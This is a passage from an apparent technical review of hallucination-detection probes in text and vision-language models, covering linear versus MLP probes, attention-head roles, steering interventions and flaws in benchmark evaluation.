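Lee and colleagues asked a similar question about hidden states in text-only models. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual and hallucinated texts from three datasets (TruthfulQA, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial) and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The best layers were in the middle for Llama (12 to 14 of 32) and Mistral (14 to 16 of 32), and somewhat later for Qwen (18 of 28). The table shows the AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

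| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference alone | 0.834 |
| Mean difference and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| MLP, 256 hidden units | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression, mean difference removed | 0.499 |

The simplest classifier subtracts the average faithful hidden state from the average hallucinated one and uses the difference, D, as its weights. It scores 0.834 even though it uses only one direction, which accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in the hidden states.

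Discriminant analysis uses S⁻¹D, the best weights from the earlier calculation about averaging heads. The covariance matrix S is hard to estimate because a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, while TruthfulQA provides about 3,300 training examples. Shrinkage makes the estimate more stable by mixing it with a much simpler matrix. Discriminant analysis with shrinkage closed 73% of the gap between the mean difference and the L2 probe.

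Lee and colleagues conclude that the apparent complexity of the signal is mostly a problem of estimating covariances. This is a reasonable explanation of the gap, but we can't use the gap to determine whether the signal is linear, because the mean difference, discriminant analysis and logistic regression are all linear classifiers. The rise from 0.834 to 0.952 only shows that some methods choose better weights than others.

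The MLP's AUROC was within 0.002 of the L2 probe's in all nine combinations. SAPLMA, an older detector with a two-layer MLP, reached only 0.919 on the same hidden states, which also suggests that training choices matter a lot.

In theory, a linear classifier is the best possible one if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. The quadratic terms then cancel when we compare the classes' probabilities, leaving only a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that the covariances match, since the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two matrices had a correlation of at least 0.96 on TruthfulQA. But eigenvalues measure how widely the data spread, not in which directions. Two ellipses of the same shape have the same eigenvalues even if one lies at right angles to the other. Both lists are also sorted from largest to smallest, so some correlation is inevitable.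 The hidden states also failed tests of normality in all nine combinations. The MLP comparison is much stronger evidence that a linear classifier is enough.

### Why removing the mean difference gives 0.5

Removing the mean difference would reduce a linear probe to chance whatever else the hidden states contained. The 0.499 that Lee and colleagues report after this step therefore does not confirm their conclusion that the signal is a mean shift.

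Removing the mean difference means subtracting each hidden state's component along D:

x̃ = x − D(D · x) / (D · D)

The averages of the two classes used to differ by D. They now differ by D − D(D · D) / (D · D), which is zero. Let m₁ be the new average of the hallucinated training examples, m₀ that of the faithful ones, and h the share that are hallucinated. Consider a logistic regression whose weights are all zero and whose offset gives every example the probability h. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weights is

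(1/N) Σ (h − yᵢ)x̃ᵢ = h(1 − h)(m₀ − m₁) = 0

where yᵢ is 1 for a hallucinated example and 0 for a faithful one. The slope with respect to the offset is also zero. The loss of logistic regression is convex, so a point with zero slope is a minimum. Zero weights are therefore optimal on the training data, and adding an L2 penalty can only reinforce this. A probe with zero weights gives every token the same score, which means an AUROC of 0.5.

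*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a model's internal vectors, proves that all classes have the same average vector if and only if no linear predictor does better than a constant one under any convex loss. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) discusses what this means for separating two classes, such as true and false statements.

Non-linear structure could remain after the mean difference is removed. For example, faithful examples might all lie at 0 along some other direction, while hallucinated ones lie at −1 or +1 equally often. The two groups then have the same average, so a linear probe cannot fully separate them, but distance from zero identifies every hallucination. An MLP trained on the hidden states after removing the mean difference could look for such structure.

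The other directions could still help a linear probe despite the collapse. In the earlier example of two correlated heads, only the first responded to hallucinations, but the second helped cancel the first head's noise. Removing the mean difference would leave only the second head, which scores 0.5 alone. Hidden states seem to work similarly, since the mean difference alone reaches only 0.834, while the full linear probe reaches 0.952.

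### MLPs on tokens in free-form text

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest claim for non-linear probes. Liang and Wang looked for hallucinated names, dates and citations in long answers, whereas Lee and colleagues gave each text one label. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, labeled each of these entities. Liang and Wang then trained linear and MLP probes on hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the AUROC they report and the recall at a threshold that flags 10% of faithful tokens.

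| Dataset | AUROC, linear | AUROC, MLP | Recall, linear | Recall, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact, augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.173 | 0.689 |

The MLP has higher AUROC than the linear probe on three of the four datasets and higher recall on all four. Liang and Wang argue that linear probes miss subtle patterns in the hidden states. This is plausible for free text, where an invented date and an invented citation may change the hidden state in different ways.

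However, the reported AUROC equals the accuracy to four decimal places for every probe on every dataset. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold, so eight exact matches almost certainly mean that one column is a copy of the other.

Judging by the recall figures, the reported AUCs seem to be accuracies. An ROC curve plots recall against the share of faithful tokens flagged, and it normally gets steadily flatter. If such a curve passes through a recall of r when a share f of faithful tokens is flagged, the area under it is at most 1 − 2f(1 − r). For the MLP on LongFact, this limit is 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.298, or about 0.94, below the reported 0.953. Accuracies would reveal little, because hallucinated tokens are rare in long texts and a probe that never flags anything would also score well.

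The MLP leads the linear probe on the remaining metric, recall, by 1 to 4 points on three datasets and by 52 points on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA result needs checking because the MLP's recall there (0.6891) is identical to the linear probe's recall on LongFact.

The two probes may also have differed in their training loss and their inputs. Liang and Wang trained the MLP with a loss that combines four terms. One of them, focal loss, gives extra weight to examples the probe classifies poorly, and leaving it out lowered the reported AUROC by 0.37. They don't say whether the linear probe used the same loss. Another term keeps the model close to its original behaviour when it has LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to its layers. But they also say the model stayed frozen, so it is unclear whether the adapters changed the hidden states. If they did, the two probes may have read different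 hidden states.

Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difference between labelling whole texts and labelling tokens in free-form answers. They may be right, but the differences in training could also explain it. The MLP's lead on AMBER is smaller, but it is better evidence that a weighted sum can miss part of the signal, because Wang and colleagues gave both probes the same inputs and data splits.

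## Which heads give the signal, and do they cause the error?

Many heads behave differently on hallucinated tokens, so a probe usually works without any particular one. The heads that best predict an error are not necessarily the ones that cause it.

### How concentrated is the signal?

In Wang and colleagues' tests of head roles, the top 10% of heads (about 100 of the 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B) accounted for 21% to 33% of the total squared difference, well above the share expected by chance. On average, a head in this group accounted for 2.4 to 4.4 times as much as one outside it, but the remaining 90% of heads together accounted for at least two thirds of the total.

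Some of that remainder is noise. Each head's average difference was divided by its standard error, so even a head that doesn't respond to hallucinations adds about 1 to the sum of squares for each source. We can estimate the noise from the similarity between the two halves. If both halves contain the same true pattern plus independent noise, with total squared sizes of A for the pattern and B for the noise in each half, their cosine similarity is about A / (A + B). The lowest similarity in the tests was 0.757, which puts the noise at about a quarter of the total. Even then, at least 40% of the total would be real signal outside the top 10% of heads.

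A large average difference doesn't necessarily make a head important to the probe, because several heads may carry the same signal. Retraining the detector on only some of the layers tests importance more directly. Wang and colleagues did this with attention shares, and Zhang and colleagues did it with head outputs. The table shows their results on POPE.

| Layers used | Role-Break (AUROC, six models) | VIB-Probe (AUPRC, LLaVA-1.5-7B) |
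|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 79.1 | 68.7 |
| First half | 95.6 | 73.8 |
| Middle half | 96.2 | 91.5 |
| Last quarter | 95.5 | 89.7 |
| All | 96.5 | 97.0 |

The location of the signal seems to depend on what the detector measures. A detector that uses attention shares works almost as well with the first half of the layers as with all of them, which means much of the signal must be redundant. A detector that uses head outputs scores 23 points lower with the first half than with the whole model. The two detectors also use different classifiers, which could explain some of this contrast. AUROC and AUPRC are similar on POPE because half the tokens are hallucinated.

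Zhang and colleagues suggest that shallow layers do worse because information from the image and the text hasn't fully mixed there. But on COCO captions, the Role-Break detector reached an AUROC of 91.9 with only the first quarter of the layers. If the shallow layers carry little information about the image, some of this score may come from which word the model is writing or how long the caption is so far.

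The direction of the signal also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each head's image share alone, which shows whether the head attends more or less to the image on hallucinated tokens. The overall direction reversed between POPE and COCO captions, and the layers with the strongest effect differed between LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

This reversal may have more to do with the tasks than with hallucination. On POPE, the hallucinated and faithful tokens are different answers to the same question about the same image, while in captions they are different words at different places in the text. Whatever the explanation, we can't say that a head "looks away from the image" during hallucinations without naming the task.

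### Attention divergence in text-only models

Van Dijk's May 2026 study of three text-only models examines individual heads more closely. His L1 probes use each head's divergence from uniform attention, averaged over the tokens of an answer, to predict whether the answer is correct. He labelled each answer by comparing the model's text, chosen option or final number with a reference answer. The table shows the probes' AUROC.

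| Dataset | Task | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | Short factual answers | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | Answers that combine several facts | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The probe worked well above chance in every test, but some of these figures need checking. On TriviaQA, the Llama and Mistral results are identical in AUROC, accuracy and calibration error, including the standard deviations, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Each TruthfulQA run used only 272 questions, fewer than the number of heads in any of the three models.

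Answer length may also contribute. On TriviaQA, length alone had an AUROC of 0.36 for correct answers, so ranking shorter answers as more likely to be correct would give 0.64. The probe can pick up length because divergence from uniform depends on the length of the text. A probe can use a reverse correlation as well as a positive one by giving the feature a negative weight, although Van Dijk treats 0.36 as a weak reverse correlation that poses no problem.

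Part of the signal exists before the model writes anything. On TriviaQA, divergence gave an AUROC of 0.767 when measured over the prompt alone and 0.871 when measured over the answer. The signal in the prompt can't be a reaction to a wrong answer, so the probe is probably also detecting how difficult the question is.

Van Dijk tested whether a few heads carried the signal by deleting the heads with the largest weights from the probe's inputs, leaving the language model unchanged. The results are for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA.

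| Heads deleted from the probe's inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.858 |
| Top 5 | 0.857 |
| Top 10 | 0.853 |
| Top 20 | 0.862 |
| Top 50 | 0.872 |
| First third of the layers | 0.849 |
| Middle third | 0.844 |
| Last third | 0.862 |

Deleting 50 heads didn't lower the score, so the probe doesn't need any particular small group of heads. Deleting the middle layers lowered the score the most, and van Dijk concludes that the signal depends mainly on the early and middle layers.

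That conclusion is weak because the differences are small. For the same model and dataset, the AUROC is 0.835 in the main results, 0.858 at the start of the deletion test and 0.871 in the comparison with the prompt, although all three seem to describe the same measurement. This unexplained spread of 0.036 is larger than the spread across the deletion results.

Van Dijk also reports that extreme divergence occurs mainly at factual words. Names made up 73% of the words in the top 1%, but they also made up about two thirds of all 1,445 words in the sample. The top 1% is only about 15 words, so roughly 11 of them were names, where we would expect about 10 from their share of the sample.

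### Why the selected heads change between datasets

The L1 probes selected different heads for different datasets, and no head appeared for all four. Of the 71 heads that van Dijk lists for the three models, nine appear for more than one dataset. Head 2 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B is the most widely shared, selected for every dataset except TruthfulQA.

This does not necessarily mean that each dataset has its own signal, because L1 selection is unstable when heads are correlated. Suppose two heads always give the same measurement r. The probe's score then includes (w₁ + w₂)r, so only the sum of the two weights matters. If the best sum is 1, the penalties for three ways of dividing it are:

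| Weights | L1 penalty, \|w₁\| + \|w₂\| | L2 penalty, w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The L2 penalty is lowest when the heads share the weight, but the L1 penalty is the same however they divide it. With an L1 penalty, a small difference between datasets can therefore determine which head the probe selects.

Correlated heads would also explain the deletion results. When the selected head is removed from the inputs, the probe can instead use a similar head that previously had a weight of zero.

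Random sampling doesn't explain all the differences, though. Van Dijk repeated the selection ten times with different random samples, and some heads were selected every time on one dataset but never on the others. For example, the probe selected head 2 in layer 22 of Qwen3-4B in all ten runs on TruthfulQA and in none on the other datasets. Training a probe on one dataset and measuring its score on another would be a better test of a shared signal, because it doesn't require the same heads to be selected twice. Overlap between models is even less informative than overlap between datasets, because head numbers are arbitrary.

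### Copying heads

Bazarova and colleagues found more agreement between datasets with TOHA, their detector based on the strongest links between an answer and its prompt. Four heads in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B separated hallucinated from supported answers on all three datasets compared. TOHA scores each head separately, so two heads with the same signal both rank high, whereas an L1 probe may keep only one. The datasets were also more alike than van Dijk's, because the prompt always contained the text the answer should rely on.

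Many of the heads that TOHA selects are copying heads, also called induction heads. Such a head attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. If an article mentions "Marie Curie" and the model has just written "Marie", the head attends to the earlier "Curie" and makes the model more likely to write it. If there is no earlier occurrence, the head typically attends to the first token of the sequence.

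Bazarova and colleagues saw this fallback in hallucinated answers, where the selected heads often attended strongly to the first token. The heads did this less in supported answers. The researchers then ranked all the heads in the two models by how strongly they copy. The heads TOHA selected most often were frequently among the top 25, a group that includes fewer than 3% of the heads in either model.

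This account of why TOHA works is plausible, because a model that invents a detail has nothing in the prompt to copy. But TOHA treats strong attention as a short link, so if the first token counts as part of the prompt, attending to it also connects the answer to the prompt. The score can rise on hallucinated answers only if this link is weaker than the copying link it replaces.

Bazarova and colleagues also ran TOHA on each model's four strongest copying heads, which can be chosen without hallucination labels. The table shows the AUROC for these heads and for the usual selection. MS MARCO is a set of questions with long answers.

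| Model | Dataset | Heads chosen with labels | Top four copying heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CoQA | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | CoQA | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | MS MARCO | 0.76 | 0.66 |

For Llama-2-7B, copying heads alone detect hallucinations almost as well as the selected heads. For Mistral-7B, they score 10 to 12 points lower than the selected heads, so other heads must contribute to the signal. Copying is also a poor sign of faithfulness when faithful text rephrases its source, as good summaries often do. This may be one reason TOHA does worse on summaries than on short answers.

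### A signal from feed-forward blocks

Attention heads may not be the best place to look for the signal. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, traced the signal of a hidden-state probe back through the network and found it mainly in the feed-forward blocks. Their probe uses the internals of a second, frozen model, not those of the model that wrote the text. The second model reads a source text and a continuation, and a linear probe on its hidden state at the last token predicts whether the source supports the continuation.

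With Gemma-2-9B as the reader, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries. On 2,000 short stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning, it reached 0.75. Language models wrote the test sentences from instructions, so the errors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

To find the source of the signal, O'Neill and colleagues calculated a contribution for every head and every feed-forward block. If u is what a component adds to the hidden state and g is the gradient of the probe's score s with respect to that hidden state, then

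contribution = g · u

A contribution of 0.5 means increasing the component's output by 10% would raise s by about 0.05. They averaged the contributions over the tokens of the last sentence and over the 100 highest-scoring examples in each dataset.

On all three datasets, the feed-forward blocks in layers 7 and 8 raised the score of a probe at layer 10, and the one in layer 9 lowered it. The other blocks contributed almost nothing. The contributions of individual heads varied around zero, and the top-ranked heads differed between datasets.

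Attention may still be necessary for detecting the error. A feed-forward block processes each position separately, so it can compare the last sentence with the source only if attention has already brought in information from the source. Many heads may share that work, each contributing a little. Averaging could also hide heads that raise the score in some examples and lower it in others. The result is better evidence about where the model computes the final signal than about where the information comes from. It also comes from a model reading finished text, and a model generating text may rely on different components.

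O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether the probe's direction affects what a model writes. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B and added its direction, multiplied by a number between −60 and +60, to the model's layer 10 at the start of a summary. GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained a hallucination.

| Multiplier | Summaries with hallucinations | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | Under 5% |
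| −60 | 35% | 84% |

Changing the direction makes the model hallucinate less but repeat itself much more. The direction may partly represent whether text is new or repeated. A search of a million text passages supports this, because the passages with the lowest probe scores consistently contained repetition. A repetitive summary leaves less room for unsupported details, so the lower hallucination rate does not necessarily mean the model is more accurate.

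### Prediction and causation

A head's unusual behaviour may predict a hallucination because it causes the error, because it results from the error, or because both result from something else, such as a blurred image. Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of changing any heads, so they leave open whether the deviations they measured are a cause, a consequence or an attempted self-correction.

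The model computes the measured attention only after choosing the token, so the deviation can't have caused that token. It could be a response to the token, including an attempt to correct it, or it could affect what the model writes next. A similar deviation might already exist one step earlier, when the model is choosing the token, but the detector doesn't measure it there.

To show that a head contributes to an error, researchers have to change the head's output or attention before the model chooses the token. They also have to show that the change affects errors in particular, because almost any large change to a network affects its output. A change that reduces hallucinations might also make the model say less or stop it from naming real objects.

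### Shifting the most accurate heads

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) described an early intervention on heads in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a linear probe on the output of each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA. They ranked the heads by how accurately their probes classified held-out answers and selected the best few dozen.

While the model wrote an answer, they shifted the output x of each selected head at every step:

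x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is a direction of length 1 that points from false towards true answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. The shift is the same for every question. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, it raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger shifts made the answers more truthful but less helpful.

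Li, Patel and colleagues tried setting θ to the probe's weights and to the difference between the average outputs on true and false answers. The mean difference worked better, even though the probe's weights are designed to separate the two classes.

The earlier example of two correlated measurements, of which only the first differs between the classes, shows how this can happen. The best weights for classification are

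S⁻¹D = (2.78, −2.22)

The negative weight helps classify an output by removing noise, but shifting along these weights is a poor way to change one. The shift lowers the second number by 0.8 for every 1 it adds to the first, although the second number has the same average for true and false answers. Because the two numbers normally rise and fall together, the shift also creates a combination that later layers rarely receive. A shift along the mean difference, (1, 0), changes only the first number.

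The experiment shows that these heads can influence whether an answer is truthful. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original errors, because a large enough shift could change an answer even at a head that normally doesn't affect it. High probe accuracy doesn't prove that they caused the errors either, since a head may carry information that the model never uses.

### Suppressing heads that raise the detector's score

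Zhang and colleagues select heads afresh at every step. Their method first calculates VIB-Probe's score s before the model chooses a token. If s is above a threshold, it finds the gradient gₕ of s with respect to each head's output oₕ. Multiplying that output by a number a changes s at the rate

ds/da = gₕ · oₕ, at a = 1

The method picks the heads for which this rate is largest in either direction. It scales down those with a positive rate and leaves the others alone:

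a = 1 − λ max(0, gₕ · oₕ)

In an invented example with λ = 0.1, a head with a rate of 2 keeps 80% of its output, while a head with a rate of −2 keeps all of it. The model then repeats the step with the reduced outputs and chooses a token.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on captions of 500 COCO photographs, scored with both versions of CHAIR, and on POPE.

| Model | Heads | Captions with an absent object | Mentioned objects that are absent | POPE accuracy |
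|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unchanged | 59.3% | 18.2% | 82.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Suppressed | 44.9% | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Unchanged | 40.7% | 11.8% | 84.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Suppressed | 32.1% | 8.7% | 88.2% |

These improvements in the output are real, but they don't confirm the claim that the selected heads have a strong causal influence on hallucinations. The gradient passes through the detector but not the language model, so it identifies the heads the detector relies on. Scaling those heads down will usually lower the detector's score whether or not it improves the caption.

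We would need to compare this improvement with the effect of scaling down the same number of randomly chosen heads at the same steps before crediting it to the choice of heads. PAI, which increases attention to the image without using a hallucination probe, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mention an object missing from the image to 46.7%, only 1.8 points above VIB-Probe's result. This suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on the probe's choice of heads. CHAIR can also improve when captions mention fewer objects, so it would help to know how many real objects the captions still included.

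### Ranking heads by removal

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B without a probe, by removing one head at a time and measuring how much the probability of hallucinated tokens fell. The 20 heads with the largest effect were mostly in the middle and upper layers, and were most concentrated in the middle.

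These 20 heads attended much more to text than to the image. The table compares them with the average over all heads and with the 20 heads whose removal had the least effect. The last column converts the ratio into the image's share of the combined attention.

| Heads | Text attention divided by image attention | Image share |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect | 5.1 | 16% |
| Average | 2.4 | 29% |
| Smallest effect | 1.5 | 40% |

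Sun and colleagues also compared the heads' attention with that of Vicuna-7B, the language model on which LLaVA is based. The cosine similarity was 0.81 for the heads with the largest effect and 0.69 for those with the smallest. The researchers suggest that the heads with the largest effect kept more of their attention patterns from before the model was trained to use images.

Removing a head is a more direct test than reading a probe's weights, because it shows how changing the model affects the token in question. But a head that helps the model name any object, real or not, would also rank high. Measuring how much the probability of correct object names falls would distinguish these heads from ones specific to hallucination. Removing heads one at a time can also miss heads that do the same job, because each can compensate for the other's loss. A study mentioned earlier also found that switching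 off some heads raised the hallucination rate.

Sun and colleagues then multiplied the top 20 heads' attention weights on text by 0.1 and on the image by 3.5 while the model wrote captions. For a head with the group's average ratio, this changes the balance from 5.1 to 1 in favour of text to about 7 to 1 in favour of the image. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.8% to 32.1%, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 13.7% to 9.9%. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, rose from 27.6 to 30.5, so the change didn't reduce hallucinations at the expense of other skills.

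This is good evidence that the balance of attention in these heads affects hallucination. But the choice of heads may not matter, because the same change to 20 other heads in the same layers might also help. This explanation also fits only some hallucinations, since one of Wang and colleagues' three clusters of hallucinated words already had unusually high attention to the image.

The three studies all used LLaVA-1.5-7B but ranked its heads differently. Wang and colleagues ranked them by how much their attention differs on hallucinated tokens, Zhang and colleagues by their effect on a detector, and Sun and colleagues by the effect of removing them. Comparing the rankings on the same captions would show whether probes find the heads that matter to the output. Two random lists of 20 heads out of 1,024 share 0.4 heads on average, so even four shared heads would be far more than chance. If the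 lists differed, suppressing the heads in each list, and random heads from the same layers for comparison, would show which list affects the model's errors.

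## Does a high score mean that the probe catches the model's own mistakes?

On yes/no questions, a detector can score well and still miss most of the model's own mistakes, because the tests consist largely of errors the model would not have made. Captions are a better test because the model generates every word.

### What forced answers measure

Wang and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 86.4% of POPE questions correctly when it chooses its own answer. Their test forces both answers to every question, so the hallucinated token in those cases is the answer that the model would have rejected. It is a mistake that the model makes on its own in only the other 13.6% of cases.

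A detector can therefore do well just by checking which answer the model prefers. Suppose it flags a forced token whenever the model would have given the other answer. If a is the model's accuracy, the detector flags a share a of the hallucinated tokens and a share 1 − a of the faithful ones. It puts a share a² of the pairs in the right order and ties on a share 2a(1 − a). Ties count as half, so

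AUROC = a² + a(1 − a) = a

This detector would reach an AUROC of 0.864 on POPE. But it would never flag an answer that the model actually gives, so it would catch none of the model's mistakes.

The probability of the forced token is a graded version of the same idea. It reaches an AUROC of 93.30 on POPE and 90.48 on AMBER for LLaVA-1.5-7B, without any training. If "Yes" and "No" share all the probability between them, we can estimate how well it would do on the model's own answers. Let A be the AUROC with which the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Then

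AUROC = a² + 2a(1 − a)A

The first term covers pairs of tokens from two questions that the model gets right, where the hallucinated token is always the less probable one. The second covers pairs where it gets one right and the other wrong. If it gets both wrong, the order is always wrong. With a = 0.864 and an AUROC of 0.933, A is only about 0.79. The same calculation for AMBER, where the model's accuracy is 83.5%, gives about 0.75. These are rough estimates, partly because the POPE figures are averages over three subsets.

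The formula doesn't apply to the Role-Break detector, which uses more than the token's probability, but counting pairs still gives a lower limit on its AUROC for the model's own answers. A user needs the detector to rank the model's own wrong answers above its right ones. Pairs of one wrong and one right answer from the model make up a share a(1 − a) of the total, or about 12% on POPE. The detector's AUROC of 96.98 means it orders about 3% of all pairs wrongly. In the worst case, all of those errors are among the model's own pairs, and the AUROC on them is about 0.74. On AMBER, the worst case is about 0.86. The true figures could be much higher, but Wang and colleagues don't report them.

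### Two controls for the forced answer

Wang and colleagues ran two controls to check whether the forced word itself explains the detector's success on POPE. In the first, a probe received only the forced answer, "Yes" or "No". Its AUROC was 0.500 for all six models. This result was inevitable because the correct answer to half the questions is "Yes", so each word is hallucinated equally often. The control doesn't rule out that a probe combines the word with other information.

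The separate probes for forced "Yes" and forced "No" tokens are a more useful control, with AUROCs from 0.924 to 0.978. The word is always the same within each group, so it can't explain these scores.

But a forced "Yes" is a hallucination exactly when the object is absent, so a probe can succeed by picking up whether the model has detected the object. The model needs some estimate of this before it answers, and that estimate may still influence its attention at the answer token, whichever word the researchers force. If so, the probe could score well even if the attention pattern is not a response to an error.

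A probe at the last token of the prompt, before either answer appears, could help distinguish these explanations. If this probe predicted the object's presence equally well, the reaction to the forced word would add little to the prediction. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

### Using the probe to change answers

In a closer test, Wang and colleagues let each model give its own answers, then flipped those that the probe classified as hallucinated. The table shows accuracy before and after flipping, and the net share of errors that flipping removed.

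| Model | POPE accuracy | Errors removed | AMBER accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.4 → 89.3 | 21% | 83.5 → 91.3 | 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.5 → 90.3 | 22% | 84.4 → 93.2 | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5 → 92.4 | 28% | 89.0 → 94.6 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 → 92.1 | 23% | 88.5 → 93.2 | 41% |
| InstructBLIP | 84.1 → 84.4 | 2% | 75.6 → 83.2 | 31% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 65.7 → 84.5 | 55% | 50.3 → 85.5 | 71% |

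Flipping a flagged answer corrects it if it was wrong and makes it wrong if it was right, so the accuracy after flipping equals the share of the model's own answers that the probe classifies correctly. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, this is 89.3%, compared with 86.4% for a detector that never flags anything. This 2.9-point advantage is much smaller than one might expect from an AUROC of 97.

Wang and colleagues also report only the net change in errors, which doesn't show how often the probe is wrong. In 1,000 POPE questions, flipping answers reduces LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors from 136 to 107. The probe might have corrected 29 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 80 and spoiled 51.

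The LLaVA and Qwen models showed almost no net gain on POPE's adversarial questions, which ask about objects that are absent from the image but often appear alongside those in it. On the same questions, the probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B has an AUROC of 94.3 with forced answers. A probe can therefore score high on forced answers even when the model's own answers barely improve.

Some of the gains elsewhere may come from what the probe learned about the benchmark. Wang and colleagues warn that MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have a strong bias towards "Yes", so flipping answers partly corrects this bias. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of about 0.7 when an object is absent and 0.95 when it is present. It answers "Yes" every time, but someone with labelled examples could fix this without measuring attention heads, by requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for a "Yes".

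The object named in a question may also hint at the answer. In the subset with randomly chosen absent objects, the answer is more likely to be no for a rare object such as a toaster, because few photographs contain one. A probe might learn this pattern if attention shares reveal which object the question names. Wang and colleagues compare flipping answers with only the unchanged model. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the question's wording and the model's yes/no probabilities.

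Even the accuracy of the unchanged model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report 82.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, which is 3.8 points lower than the figure Wang and colleagues report. That difference is larger than the 2.9-point gain from flipping.

### Mistakes in the model's own captions

In Wang and colleagues' test on COCO captions, each model writes its own text, so the hallucinated nouns are its own mistakes. The Role-Break detector still has an AUROC of 92.93 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, while token probability falls to 48.56, about chance. The model generated both the real and the invented objects, so a detector can't succeed by picking out words the model would not have produced itself. This is the best evidence that the probe detects the model's own errors, although the labels contain mistakes and the probe might partly recognise which nouns a model tends to invent.

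InstructBLIP wrote the descriptions in M-HalDetect, so when researchers feed them to another model, they measure how that model's heads respond to InstructBLIP's errors rather than the model's own. The Role-Break detector's AUROC is 83.7 for InstructBLIP and averages 84.6 for the other five models, so there is no sign that the detector works better on a model's own text. Zhang and colleagues' caption test has a similar limitation because LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote all the captions, including those used to test the other three models.

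Text-only benchmarks can also have this problem. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of 22 detection methods, points out that popular datasets such as HaluEval and TruthfulQA supply both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A detector may then respond to differences in wording, whether or not the model is uncertain. Lee and colleagues used supplied texts of this kind when they measured an average AUROC of 0.952 for hidden-state probes. A classifier trained only on the text would show how much of such a score the wording can explain.

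### Why scores from different papers disagree

VIB-Probe scored much higher on AMBER and COCO captions in Wang and colleagues' rerun than in its original paper. Most of the other detectors that both papers tested differ in the same direction, as the AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B show:

| Detector | AMBER, VIB-Probe paper | AMBER, Role-Break paper | COCO, VIB-Probe paper | COCO, Role-Break paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
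| Token probability | 64.74 | 90.48 | 54.45 | 48.56 |
| Hidden-state probe | 77.53 | 97.09 | 72.33 | 88.39 |
| MetaToken | 74.60 | 96.41 | 67.28 | 88.44 |
| DHCP | 82.07 | 93.89 | 74.06 | 81.95 |
| VIB-Probe | 82.95 | 96.44 | 75.24 | 91.01 |

All four trained detectors score higher in the second paper, so its versions of the tests are probably easier. The ranking on AMBER also changes, with VIB-Probe scoring 5.4 points above the hidden-state probe in one paper and 0.7 points below it in the other.

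For captions, much of the difference probably comes from labelling whole sentences instead of single nouns. If a sentence names four real objects and an invented one, Zhang and colleagues' probe has to detect the error from the last token, which may come several words later.

The share of hallucinated examples also seems to differ between the two papers. Token probability performs near chance on captions in both, and the AUPRC of a near-chance detector roughly equals the share of hallucinated examples. Token probability's AUPRC is 33.9 in the first paper and 21.3 in the second, which suggests that about a third of the sentences in the first and a fifth of the nouns in the second were hallucinated. We therefore couldn't compare the papers' AUPRC figures directly even if the detectors were identical.

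The difference on AMBER is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller sample of questions, which gives a trained detector less to learn from. But that doesn't explain why the AUROC of token probability, which needs no training, differs by almost 26 points.

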